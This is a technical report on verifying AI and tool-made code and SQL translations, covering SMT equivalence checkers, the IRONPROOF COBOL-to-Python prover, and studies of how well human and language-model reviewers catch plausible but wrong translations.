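COBOL tax  = 0.12x if x <= 47150,  else 0.22x if x <= 100525,
             else 0.24x if x <= 191950, else 0.32x
Python tax = 0.12x if x < 47150,   else 0.22x if x < 100525,
             else 0.24x if x < 191950,  else 0.32x
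```

The checker asks an SMT solver for a value of x at which the two taxes differ. The solver can give three answers:

| Solver's answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Satisfiable, with a value of x | A counterexample: the formulas differ at this income |
| Unsatisfiable | The formulas agree on every income in the range |
| Unknown | The solver ran out of time or could not handle the formulas |

Here the solver Z3 returned 191,950, one of the three thresholds. It doesn't have to try incomes one by one, because it can work from the conditions in the two formulas. The COBOL formula charges 24% only if the income x is above 100,525 and at most 191,950, and the Python formula charges 32% only if x is at least 191,950, so 191,950 is the only income that meets both conditions.

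With all three thresholds corrected, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", but the programs still differ. The COBOL program stores the tax in a field with two decimal places, and the formulas omit this limit. For an income of 47,149.99, COBOL stores 5,657.99, while the Python function returns 5,657.9988, which rounds to 5,658.00. In the lowest bracket, the two results match exactly for only one income in 25.

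A loose model can also raise false alarms. If the Python version tested `x < 47150.01` instead of `x <= 47150`, it would agree with COBOL on every income in whole cents. But a solver that treats x as any real number could return 47,150.005 as a counterexample, even though the income field can't hold that value.

### Turning a query into a formula

For a query, the unknown input is a whole database. Ding and colleagues use an example with a table of hotels. One query lists hotels with fewer than four stars, then uses UNION ALL to add hotels that cost less than 500. The other lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. For any possible row t, these formulas give the number of times it appears in each result:

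f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]

f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4]

Here hotel(t) is the number of copies of t in the table, and a condition in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false. The solver searches for a row where f₁ and f₂ differ. A three-star hotel that costs 400 is a counterexample, because it appears twice in the first result and once in the second.

*VeriEQL* creates a fixed number of rows with unknown values, each with a marker for whether the row exists, and follows them through every step of both queries. It adds the database's constraints to the formula, so that any counterexample is a database that could really occur. The formulas become long. According to Ding and colleagues, the hotel example needs 179 symbols even if the table has at most one row.

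Small databases expose most differences. Ding and colleagues tested their own bounded checker, SQLution, on 271 pairs of queries that were not equivalent, each made up of a language model's answer to an English question and the reference answer. SQLution found counterexamples for 191 pairs with at most one distinct row per table, 257 with two, 265 with three and 269 with four. The last two pairs needed a limit of ten rows.

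Some differences appear only in databases with far more rows. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) gives the example of a query that finds weather stations with more than 150 rainy days in a year. A bounded checker reported within seconds that two versions of the query were equivalent. It had examined only databases too small for any station to have that many rainy days, so both versions always returned nothing. Its answer happened to be right, but it would have given the same answer if a translator had changed `> 150` to `>= 150`, because exposing that mistake takes a station with exactly 150 rainy days.

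A proof can cover databases of any size by reasoning about one arbitrary row. Take the Discourse queries, which find active users in group 8861, and let N be the number of times a user appears in the group's membership list. The original query returns the user once if N is above 0, while the rewritten query returns N copies. The schema forbids duplicate memberships, so N is 0 or 1 and both queries return the user the same number of times, however many users there are. Ke and colleagues formalize this argument in the Rocq proof assistant and prove that adding the same LIMIT to both queries keeps them equivalent.

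The argument fails without the ban on duplicates, so a migration team needs to know which constraints a proof uses. SeQLean can identify them from a list of candidates. For each constraint that a rewrite needs, it returns a database that violates the constraint and on which the rewrite fails. For example, if a rewrite assumes that every order belongs to a known customer, SeQLean returns a database with one order and no customers.

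### What the SQL checkers cover

Cosette (2017) was one of the first automated checkers for SQL. SQLSolver (2023) and QED (2024) are later provers, and VeriEQL appeared in the same year as QED. The 2026 tools are SQLution, SeQLean and Logos, the prover that Ke and colleagues built. All of them count duplicate rows except SeQLean, which treats every table and result as a set. All of them model NULL except Cosette, whose underlying definition of SQL leaves it out. They differ more in the size of database they cover, their treatment of row order and the features they can't handle:

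| Checker | Databases covered | Row order | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosette | Any size for proofs, limited for counterexamples | Ignored | No foreign keys |
| SQLSolver | Any size | Handled if the sorting clauses of both queries match | Only approximates the product of two columns |
| QED | Any size | Mostly ignored | Does not model what SUM or AVG calculates |
| VeriEQL | Up to a chosen number of rows | Compared if the queries sort | Treats text and dates as integers |
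| SQLution | Up to a chosen number of distinct rows | Compared, including LIMIT and OFFSET | No window functions |
| SeQLean | Any size | Ignored | No LIMIT |
| Logos | Any size | Considers every legal order | Takes about an hour per pair |

Ke and colleagues compared four of these tools on 389 pairs of queries, mostly from database optimizers. Logos settled 338 pairs, SQLSolver 249, QED 213 and Cosette 50. Of the 104 pairs in which order matters, Logos settled 76 and SQLSolver 43, a proportionally wider gap.

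Logos relies on a language model to write its proofs, but Rocq checks every step, so a bad draft wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Rocq rejected about 95% of the 53,565 drafts the model submitted. The process is slow. The median pair that Logos solved took 60 minutes, compared with 1.7 seconds for SQLSolver.

Emani and colleagues decided in 2025 that constraint solvers were too slow to give a language model feedback while it translates. That objection is now weaker for short queries. SQLution took a median of 8 milliseconds to find a counterexample on query pairs from English questions, counting only the pairs whose equivalence both it and an older checker could disprove. The objection still seems fair for long analytical queries.

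More seriously, some tools report "equivalent" when the result is unknown. Ding and colleagues note that bounded checkers do this by default when they run out of time. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL also wrongly accepts some simple pairs of queries that involve text. For example, it treated a query for rows where `name = 'a'` as equivalent to one where `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`. They recommend that such tools report "unknown" explicitly, which seems a minimum requirement for a migration team.

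### Two dialects but one set of rules

As published, each of the seven checkers in the table applies a single definition of SQL to both queries, so a user cannot set different dialect rules for the source and the target. If a translator copies the average-age query unchanged from PostgreSQL to MySQL, the checker receives the same text twice and cannot detect that PostgreSQL returns 20 and MySQL returns 20.5.

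The choice of rules matters even when both queries run on the same engine. An and Rigger gave VeriEQL one query using `AVG(age)` and another using `SUM(age) / COUNT(age)`, and it reported that they were equivalent. They are equivalent on MySQL but not on PostgreSQL or SQLite, where `AVG` keeps the fraction and integer division drops it.

SeQLean provides a subtler example. Gadgil and colleagues prove that these two expressions always give the same result for a group of points:

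```
REGR_INTERCEPT(y, x) + REGR_SLOPE(y, x) * AVG(x)
AVG(y)
```

The functions in the first line fit a straight line to the points, and a fitted line always passes through their average. If every x in the group is 5, calculating the slope requires dividing by zero. Lean defines the result as 0, so both expressions equal the average of y. PostgreSQL returns NULL for the slope and the intercept, so the first expression is NULL while the second is still a number. The proof is valid under Lean's rules for division, but using it to simplify a PostgreSQL report would change the report's output for this group.

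One way to compare queries in different dialects is to translate both into a common language that has a separate operator for each meaning, such as one for whole-number division and another for exact division. A checker could then safely apply a single set of rules. But this translation happens before the proof begins, and a mistake in it makes the proof irrelevant. Logos uses SQLGlot for this step, and Ke and colleagues warn that SQLGlot isn't guaranteed to preserve a query's meaning.

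An and Rigger avoid the problem by running each query on its own engine. Their tool, SQLWitness, fills small tables with NULL, two ordinary values and the constants that appear in the queries. If a query contains `age >= 20`, the tool also tries 19 and 21. It needs no model of either dialect and takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average. They used it to find the silent differences in PARROT's reference translations.

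SQLWitness can't prove equivalence, and it finds only the differences that its test values expose. It missed the difference between sorting by longitude and sorting by `ABS(longitude)` because it never tested a negative number. On two benchmarks, SQLWitness missed 50 of the 1,111 pairs that some tool had shown to be different in all ten of its runs, and VeriEQL caught about half of those 50. For a translation between dialects, it makes sense to run a tool like SQLWitness first and use a prover only if the team can state the rules of both dialects.

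### From C to Rust

C and Rust are closer to each other than COBOL and Java. Froimovich and colleagues rejected formal proof for COBOL-to-Java translation because existing tools, such as the C checker CBMC, couldn't bridge the gap between the languages. C and Rust both have whole numbers of fixed sizes, so a solver can represent those numbers bit by bit in both programs. It still needs the right rules for each language, as these two functions show:

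```
// C
unsigned char mean(unsigned char a, unsigned char b)
{ return (a + b) / 2; }

// Rust
fn mean(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 { (a + b) / 2 }
```

A C function and its Rust translation both add two numbers from 0 to 255 and halve the sum. For 200 and 100, the C function returns 150 because C converts small integers to a larger type before adding them. Rust doesn't convert them, so the sum of 300 is too large for the type. By default, a debug build then stops with an error, while a release build wraps 300 around to 44 and returns 22. An equivalence checker that treats the numbers as unbounded integers would find the functions equivalent, but one that uses Rust's rules for release builds would immediately find a counterexample.

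These functions have only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer could try them all, and agreement on every input would prove the functions equivalent. Functions that take two 32-bit numbers have too many possible inputs to try, but a solver can often still determine whether they are equivalent.

Loops and memory are harder to check. A bounded checker for programs typically repeats each loop up to a fixed number of times, so, like a check that limits the number of rows, it can miss differences that appear only beyond the limit. It may still suit the kind of mistake Hassnain found in published C-to-Rust translations. One compression program went wrong only on an empty input, which a million random tests had excluded but a bounded check would include from the start. For 81 of the 86 faulty translations that had passed their systems' own checks, those checks had never compared the programs on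 an input that exposes the defect. A solver is good at finding such inputs, provided it can handle the code.

A checker for C must either exclude inputs that cause undefined behaviour or model what one particular compiler does with them. If it excludes them, its proof doesn't cover a program that relies on signed wraparound.

### What IRONPROOF proved

Blain's tool, IRONPROOF, translates COBOL to Python with handwritten rules and then uses Z3 to check each translation. Of the 2,345 COBOL programs in the October 2026 evaluation, 1,563 produced no result that the tool could turn into a formula, mostly because they use files, embedded SQL, loops or text operations. The other 782 had these outcomes:

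| Outcome | Written by others | Written or generated by Blain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 153 | 453 | 606 |
| Only partly checked | 66 | 35 | 101 |
| Tool failed | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| Counterexample found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 291 | 491 | 782 |

The overall success rate of 77.5% is an average of two different rates, 92.3% for Blain's own programs and 52.6% for those by other people. The lower figure is more relevant to a migration, but it is probably still too optimistic. Blain also tried the tool on 75 programs from two public business applications, published by Amazon and IBM. The tool couldn't model any of the programs completely, and modeled only one of their 712 paragraphs.

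Most of the proofs also establish less than the tax example suggests. Of the 606 proved programs, 540 take no input, so they do the same thing every time. Running each version once and comparing the results would have been at least as informative, and would have included any effects of truncation. Another 37 read input, but the model leaves it out, so each proof covers only one of many possible runs. In 15 more, the input doesn't affect any of the results that the tool proved. The remaining 14 proofs cover a range of inputs that affect the result, and covering such a range is the main reason to use a solver instead of a test.

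The check does catch mistranslations. In August 2026 it found counterexamples for six of IRONPROOF's own translations, including one that counted one record too many. Blain has since made the tool stricter, and it now rejects these programs or checks them only partly, rather than translating them correctly.

But both formulas depend on the same COBOL parser. If the parser misreads a statement, both formulas contain the same error and the solver finds no difference. Blain therefore compared some of the August proofs with a real COBOL system. Of 113 programs by other people that IRONPROOF had proved equivalent at the time, 49 could run from start to finish under GnuCOBOL without outside input. In 24 of those 49, at least one variable covered by the proof had a different value.

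The main cause was truncation. IRONPROOF treats numbers as exact and unlimited, while COBOL cuts each result to fit its field. The 49 programs were also the simplest of the set, so more complicated ones might have had a higher error rate. Blain has not repeated the comparison on the current version, so 24 of 49 is a poor estimate of today's error rate, but the current version still ignores truncation.

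The comparison also exposed a problem on the Python side. IRONPROOF builds its formula from all the functions in the Python file, in the order they appear, but Python starts at one particular function when it runs the file. The two methods gave different results for 18 of the 49 programs. In 13 of those, the proof was right about the formula, which agreed with the COBOL system, but the file that a customer would have run did nothing because it called a function that contained no instructions.

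A separate IRONPROOF check looks for results that could exceed their COBOL fields. It flagged 167 of the 754 programs it could analyse, or 22.1%. Many of these overflows may never happen. For example, a two-digit record counter is safe if the file never holds 100 records. The list of flagged programs is still useful because it shows where a proof that assumes numbers can be any size is most likely to mislead.

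Blain also measured how often a language model mistranslates COBOL. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 586 programs that IRONPROOF had already proved. Of these, 94 came from three independent collections, and Z3 found counterexamples for 30 of those 94 translations (32%). Blain reports a higher failure rate for this group, 54 of 94 (57%), because that figure includes 24 translations that the tool could not verify, some of which may be correct. Across all 586 programs there were 38 counterexamples (6.5%), of which 21 involved starting values or counting and 10 involved conditions.

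Even the 32% depends on IRONPROOF's model of COBOL. If Claude had correctly truncated a result to fit its field, IRONPROOF could have counted that as an error. The April experiment also used only programs that the tool could handle, so its results can't show how the two kinds of translation compare on COBOL in general.

### What a certificate should state

IRONPROOF issues a certificate for each proof. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint of both files, the result for each variable, the inputs covered and a list of detected constructs such as file access. It also includes the exact query given to Z3, so that anyone can run it on another solver. Blain rechecked 113 of these queries in fresh runs of Z3, and every result matched the original.

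Rechecking confirms the solver's answer but not the model behind the question. To judge that, a reader needs to know which rules the model applies to each language and which parts of the program it omits. A certificate for the corrected tax program could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The COBOL file's fingerprint, with the compiler version and options |
| Target | The Python file's fingerprint, with the Python version and the function that runs first |
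| Rules for COBOL | Exact decimal numbers; no truncation, rounding or overflow |
| Rules for Python | Exact decimal numbers |
| Inputs covered | Every income from 0 to 10,000,000 |
| Results compared | Tax rate and tax amount: no counterexample |
| Left out | Storing the tax in a field with two decimal places; incomes above 10,000,000 |
| Run on both systems | Nine incomes, at and one cent either side of each threshold |

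The last row would show that the proof leaves out the COBOL program's truncation to whole cents. At 47,149.99, one cent below the first threshold, the COBOL program returns 5,657.99 and the Python function returns 5,657.9988. The team could then add the truncation to both the Python code and the model, and run the proof again.

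## Can human or AI reviewers spot a translation that is wrong but plausible?

Reviewers can't reliably spot a wrong but plausible translation just by reading the code. In one controlled experiment, programmers did no better than chance at recognizing faulty checks on short functions, although they felt fairly confident. AI reviewers vary more. The strongest catch nearly every planted change in short programs, but they can still approve a mistake that depends on a rule they have no information about.

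### Why a wrong translation can read well

Here is the savings-account interest calculation in COBOL again, with a plausible Java translation below it:

```
COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED = BALANCE * RATE / 100

interest = balance.multiply(rate)
    .divide(HUNDRED, 2, RoundingMode.HALF_EVEN);
```

The Java code's HALF_EVEN rounding causes the same error as Python's default decimal rounding, so a balance of $201.00 at 0.50% earns $1.00 instead of $1.01. Yet the code follows good practice by using exact decimals and stating its rounding rule, and HALF_EVEN looks especially suitable for a bank because programmers often call it "banker's rounding".

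To notice this, a reviewer has to know how both languages round an exact half cent. A Java programmer may know what HALF_EVEN does and assume that COBOL's ROUNDED does the same, while a COBOL programmer may know ROUNDED and make the same assumption about HALF_EVEN. Comparing the two texts closely doesn't supply the missing knowledge. It helps even less with the division slash, which looks the same in PostgreSQL and MySQL.

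Other mistakes are visible but small, like the missing equals sign in the tax program. Some look like improvements, such as replacing NOT IN with NOT EXISTS, which many style guides recommend.

### How well people judge

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. Each programmer read ten short functions, each paired with an assertion (a line of code that checks the function's result), and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

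One function returns the values that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1, but the faulty assertion requires 1, 1. The assertion fails only when a shared value is repeated in the first list, so a reader who imagines a typical input won't see the problem. Many SQL translations mishandle duplicates in the same way.

Some assertions came with an AI-written explanation, but the explanations did not help overall. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and they raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A translator that explains its choices could therefore make a reviewer more confident without improving the review.

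These were short Python functions, so the rates are only a rough guide to migrations. If a reviewer did equally well on 100 translated queries, 10 of them wrong, they would approve about 67 of the 90 good translations and 5 of the 10 bad ones. About 7% of the approved translations would still be wrong, compared with 10% before review, and the reviewer would send back about 23 good ones for repairs they didn't need.

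### Less attention for each change

People also have less time to review each change as AI writes more code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging). The number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change didn't rise.

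Reviews changed a great deal, however:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The steady revert rate is reasonable evidence that the company didn't start shipping obviously broken code. It provides almost no evidence about silent drift, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. If the bank in the example pays some customers a cent too little, probably nobody will complain. An auditor might find the error a year later, but by then other code would depend on the change, so a developer would probably write a correction instead of reverting it.

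He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code. They found no sign of this, but two weeks is too short to expose a mistake in year-end processing. They warn that both measures miss defects and incidents.

Evidence from other organizations is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although someone may have read them without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes merged without review in the projects it studied fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written changes.

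More reviews don't necessarily mean careful reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, their human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds.

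### Can models tell whether two programs are equivalent?

If people can't keep up, a team might ask a language model to compare the source and the target. Early results were poor. In 2024, Rahaman, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating SQL Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and its contemporaries struggled to judge whether two queries were equivalent. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but one of the researchers' own examples is still instructive. They label two astronomy queries as equivalent that, in simplified form, look like this:

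```
SELECT plate, day FROM spectra
WHERE plate IN (SELECT plate FROM photos);

SELECT plate, day FROM photos
WHERE plate IN (SELECT plate FROM spectra);
```

Both queries find plates that appear in both tables, but they take the date from different tables. If plate 1 has the date 100 in `spectra` and 200 in `photos`, the first query returns 100 and the second returns 200. Even specialists writing a test of SQL equivalence can miss this kind of difference, even when one row in each table is enough to show it.

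*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs were equivalent, using 2,400 pairs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On programs for graphics chips, it recognized 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, because it tended to judge programs inequivalent when a compiler had heavily rearranged the code.

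Despite that caution, o3-mini could miss small changes. It correctly accepted a rearranged program that multiplies a matrix by a vector, but it still accepted the program after the researchers deleted one of the lines that make parallel parts wait for each other. A translation with silent drift resembles this case more than the heavily rearranged programs, since nearly everything in it is right.

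Newer tests on short programs show better results. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made one to five changes to short Python programs, such as swapping plus and minus or renaming a variable, and asked models whether the original and changed versions were equivalent. The best model was right for 99.69% of the pairs. Mistral-Small-24B was right for 94.71%, but when told that a pair differed and asked which change was responsible, it was right only 54.44% of the time. Such a reviewer could correctly reject a bad translation but send the developer to fix the wrong line.

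Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a large difference. On the question of which change was responsible, Qwen3-235B improved from 43.51% to 93.51%.

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two programs were equivalent, using programs that people had written for contests in C++, Java and Python. When the two programs were in different languages, o4-mini correctly identified 81–85% of equivalent pairs and 87–93% of inequivalent pairs. In a separate analysis of pairs in the same language, it wrongly accepted 5.5% of inequivalent pairs for the easiest problems and 33.3% for the hardest. It was also more likely to accept an inequivalent pair if the two programs had a similar structure. Translations usually follow the structure of their source, so their errors may be harder for a model to catch.

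In a smaller sample of 900 pairs, o4-mini changed its answer between three identical runs for 18% of the pairs. It was consistently wrong about 81 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were also both wrong about 24 of those. The expected answers for some of these 24 may be faulty, because Sun and colleagues found problems with the expected answers in 17 of the 72 failures they examined by hand.

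Mistakes in the expected answers are common in this field. *CodeWalk* (2026) ran the programs in an existing dataset and could confirm only 159 of the 852 pairs labelled non-equivalent. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which probably do better, but measuring how much better will require more reliable expected answers.

### How IBM evaluates its COBOL translator

Froimovich and colleagues needed to evaluate each new version of IBM's COBOL-to-Java translator automatically. They had ruled out formal proof because of the gap between the two languages. Running whole translated programs wasn't yet practical, because if each of ten COBOL paragraphs has a 90% chance of being translated correctly, the whole program has only a 35% chance. Experts could review the output, but not at the scale IBM needed.

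IBM therefore combined two imperfect methods. Static checks compare the code without running it, confirming that the Java parses, reads and changes the same variables as the COBOL, calls the matching methods and sends the same commands to databases and other IBM systems. These checks are precise but narrow. They would probably pass the HALF_EVEN translation, because it reads the balance and the rate and sets the interest, as the COBOL statement does.

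A language model acting as judge then rates the translation from 1 to 7 and gives its reasons. The researchers tuned the judge's instructions by comparing its scores with those of human experts. They also tested whether it correctly ranked three versions of the same translation, each worse than the last.

To demonstrate the system, they planted three faults in one translation:

| Planted fault | Static checks | Model judge |
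|---|---|---|
| Customer number read from the wrong variable | Found | Missed |
| Wrong type of error caught | Missed | Found |
| Wrong memory-dump setting when the program aborts | Found | Described as correct |

The judge also reported a problem that didn't exist. It gave the translation 5 out of 7, which means mostly accurate with minor errors. Together, the two methods found every fault, which supports IBM's decision to combine them. However, a single demonstration can't establish an error rate.

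IBM uses these scores mainly to compare versions of its translator. A judge that misses the same kinds of mistake every time may still rank two versions correctly, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular translation is safe to use.

In a later IBM study, *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) gave four such judges from IBM's production system 100 AI-generated COBOL programs with deliberate errors. The judges found about 45–63% of the known errors. The true rates are probably lower, because the researchers counted only errors that the judge or a rule-based checker had found. The judges had particular trouble noticing omissions, such as a missing check that a file had opened properly. A translation that leaves out ROUNDED has the same kind of fault.

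These programs were new COBOL code rather than translations, and opinions differ on how well model judges assess translated code. The literature review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes them as particularly effective at it. That may be true for popular languages, but IBM's results are more relevant to COBOL, where the judge often lacks specialist knowledge. Judges can overlook mishandled missing values in ordinary code too. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common reason judges approved faulty functions, at 37%, was that they overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for null values that the description had explicitly requested.

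### When the reviewer shares the translator's mistake

A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faulty translations will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. A model that treats ROUNDED as HALF_EVEN will write the faulty interest calculation, approve it as a judge and, if asked for a test, write one that expects $1.00. Models also write weaker tests when given faulty code, and Konstantinou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning didn't remove this effect.

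Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap between ten model judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges with a correlation of r = 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to fewer than five. Choosing better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

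Programs written separately can also share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment on human programmers. They gave the same specification for a missile-defence program to many combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

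Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A migration team could compare several translations and review the cases where they disagree, but agreement would be weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

A few small tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) show how reviewers can share a blind spot. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run but did worse when a bug broke a professional convention that the code didn't mention. One program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code, while Gemini found the mistake every time. All four reviewers missed a bug that broke a rule for medical diagnosis codes.

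Zietsman planted these bugs to test the idea, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But a company's private pay rules would be at least as hard for a model to know as a published coding guideline.

### Circular validation and how to avoid it

Before translating a COBOL program, a team may have a model describe what the program does. One way to check the description is to have a second model write a new program from it, then test that program. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) criticizes this as circular validation because it tests whether the second model understands the first, not whether the description fits the original program.

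For example, the description might mention monthly interest without saying how to round it. The second model could guess the right rule, and the tests would then make a vague description look complete. If both models assumed the same wrong rule, only a comparison with the original program's output could reveal the error.

Nikita and Thiyagarajan instead extract claims from the description and check them by running the original program. If the claim is that a premium equals the base rate multiplied by a risk factor, their tool runs the COBOL program with known values and checks whether the result matches. A description with no testable claims gets no credit for this part of the benchmark.

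This removes the second model's opinion, but the result still depends on which inputs are tested. Testing with a base rate of 100 and a risk factor of 1.5 would confirm the claim, even if the program truncates other premiums to whole cents. The tool also can't run commands for databases and other mainframe systems, so it only checks them against expected patterns.

### What helps a reviewer

A counterexample is probably the most useful thing to give a reviewer. Instead of asking whether HALF_EVEN is the right rounding mode, a tool can show this:

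| Balance | Interest in COBOL | Interest in Java |
|---|---|---|
| 201.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

An accountant who knows neither language can see when the original and translated code produce different outputs, and can decide whether the difference matters. The outputs come from running the code, whereas an explanation can misdescribe it. The models that mistranslated Informix's MOD function also corrected themselves after seeing mismatched outputs. Some SQL judges already use this kind of evidence. For example, the prompt in *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) can include the results of running both queries.

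Explicit lists of semantic differences help direct reviewers to likely errors. When Li, Wei and colleagues told o3-mini that synchronization lines had been removed, it correctly rejected both faulty programs. Fandina and colleagues built a checker for more than 30 known COBOL problems and gave its warnings to the judges. With those warnings, the best judge found 74% of the known errors.

The warnings may also have distracted the judges, which found only about 45–70% of the problems they had reported without help. Some of that drop could be ordinary variation between runs, but it still seems sensible to run one review with the list and one without.

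For a migration, each item on the list should come with an input to run:

| In the source | Question for the reviewer | Input to run on both systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUNDED | What happens to an exact half cent? | A balance of 201.00 at 0.50% |
| A division slash | Are both values whole numbers? | 7 divided by 2 |
| NOT IN | Can either side be NULL? | A list that contains a NULL |
| A field with a fixed number of digits | What happens if the result doesn't fit? | The largest permitted value plus one |

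Running both the original query and the rewrite matters even when they are in the same dialect. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study in which language models proposed more than 3,100 rewrites of production queries, and about a third of the rewrites returned different results from the originals.

Matching outputs can mislead reviewers too. In one set of query pairs that VeriEQL had checked without finding a difference, a fifth were not equivalent, and two of those differed only on databases with over a thousand rows. A reviewer should therefore see which inputs produced the matching outputs. For example, twenty matching interest payments don't test the rounding rule if none of them involves half a cent.

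## What do these failures show about overseeing AI?

A reviewer who doubts the rounding in a translated interest calculation can run the COBOL program on a balance of $201.00 and see the right answer. Many people who check AI work have no such program to run. That difference suggests an argument about oversight in general:

1. Translation is a favourable case for oversight, because a running source often supplies the right answers.
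2. Wrong translations still get past compilers, reviewers and most tests.
3. Many other tasks that people give to AI have no such reference.
4. People should therefore put even less trust in approval based on plausibility when they check those other tasks.

### How well the premises hold up

A running source program provides an objective standard for grading a translation. There is often no such standard when an agent writes a new program, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose translation for their benchmark.

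Even so, checking can take much longer than translating. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting in Rust the Python service that connects customers to its Claude models. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. Testing and human review then took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Teams of Claude agents used the old service's output as the standard, and tracked down and fixed the differences. Anthropic explains that code for live systems is easier to generate than to verify, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers. Since Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool, it has little reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

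Wrong translations can pass the checks that teams usually run. Compilers accepted nearly every translation in RepoMod-Bench, and the tests that Ferenczi and colleagues ran on a large COBOL program missed more than half of the planted faults. But Hassnain found that comparisons generally worked if they covered the full output on a suitable input.

Even a good test suite can miss errors in a translation. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and its co-founder used Claude to translate it from Zig to Rust. Anthropic describes the project in its guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. The agents produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks, and the result passed all of Bun's existing tests. After the team merged the code, 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) were found. That is few for a program of that size, but the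 count includes only the regressions that somebody noticed.

Some tasks are easier to check than translation. Anyone can verify a Sudoku solution by checking each row, column and box, and a proof assistant can check a mathematical proof. But unlike a translation, a market forecast or a design for new software has no earlier version to run and compare it with. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks verifiable answers.

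The conclusion also assumes that reviewers are no better at judging other work than at judging translations, which may be false. A reviewer of COBOL-to-Java code has to know the rounding rules of both languages, while a lawyer checking a contract summary can compare it with the contract. The failures in translation therefore don't show that approved errors are more common elsewhere.

These failures support the conclusion that people can't easily find out how often their approvals are wrong when they have no reference to check against. A bank that approves the HALF_EVEN interest calculation can discover the mistake by comparing two ledgers, but a company that approves a flawed market forecast may never learn whether the analysis was wrong or the company was unlucky. The company should be less confident in its approvals than the bank because nobody has measured its error rate, even if that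 rate happens to be low.

### Objections

Models are improving so fast that today's error rates may soon be irrelevant, but reviewers could still miss as many faults if companies translate more code. Suppose the share of faulty translations falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers still miss half of the faulty ones. Then 1,000 translations would contain 5 undetected faults instead of 50, but a company that translated ten times as much code would be back to 50. The remaining faults would probably also be harder to notice, because developers and agents remove the ones that their tests reveal.

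Human programmers also make mistakes in migrations, so comparing AI with perfection would be unfair. A proper comparison would give human and AI teams the same programs and test the results the same way, but nobody appears to have published one for whole programs. SQL experts found errors in more than half of BIRD Mini-Dev's examples, which suggests that people's error rates can be high, although the annotators who wrote those examples were writing queries from English questions rather than translating code.

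Companies have published more favourable figures for AI. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* describes one such case, and the software company also reports lower error rates since it moved its development to AI agents. However, the 231 days were an estimate, and no human team did the same migration for comparison. AI may well make fewer mistakes than people, which would be a reason to use it. It would not be a reason to approve AI translations because they look right, since a faulty translation can look just as convincing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

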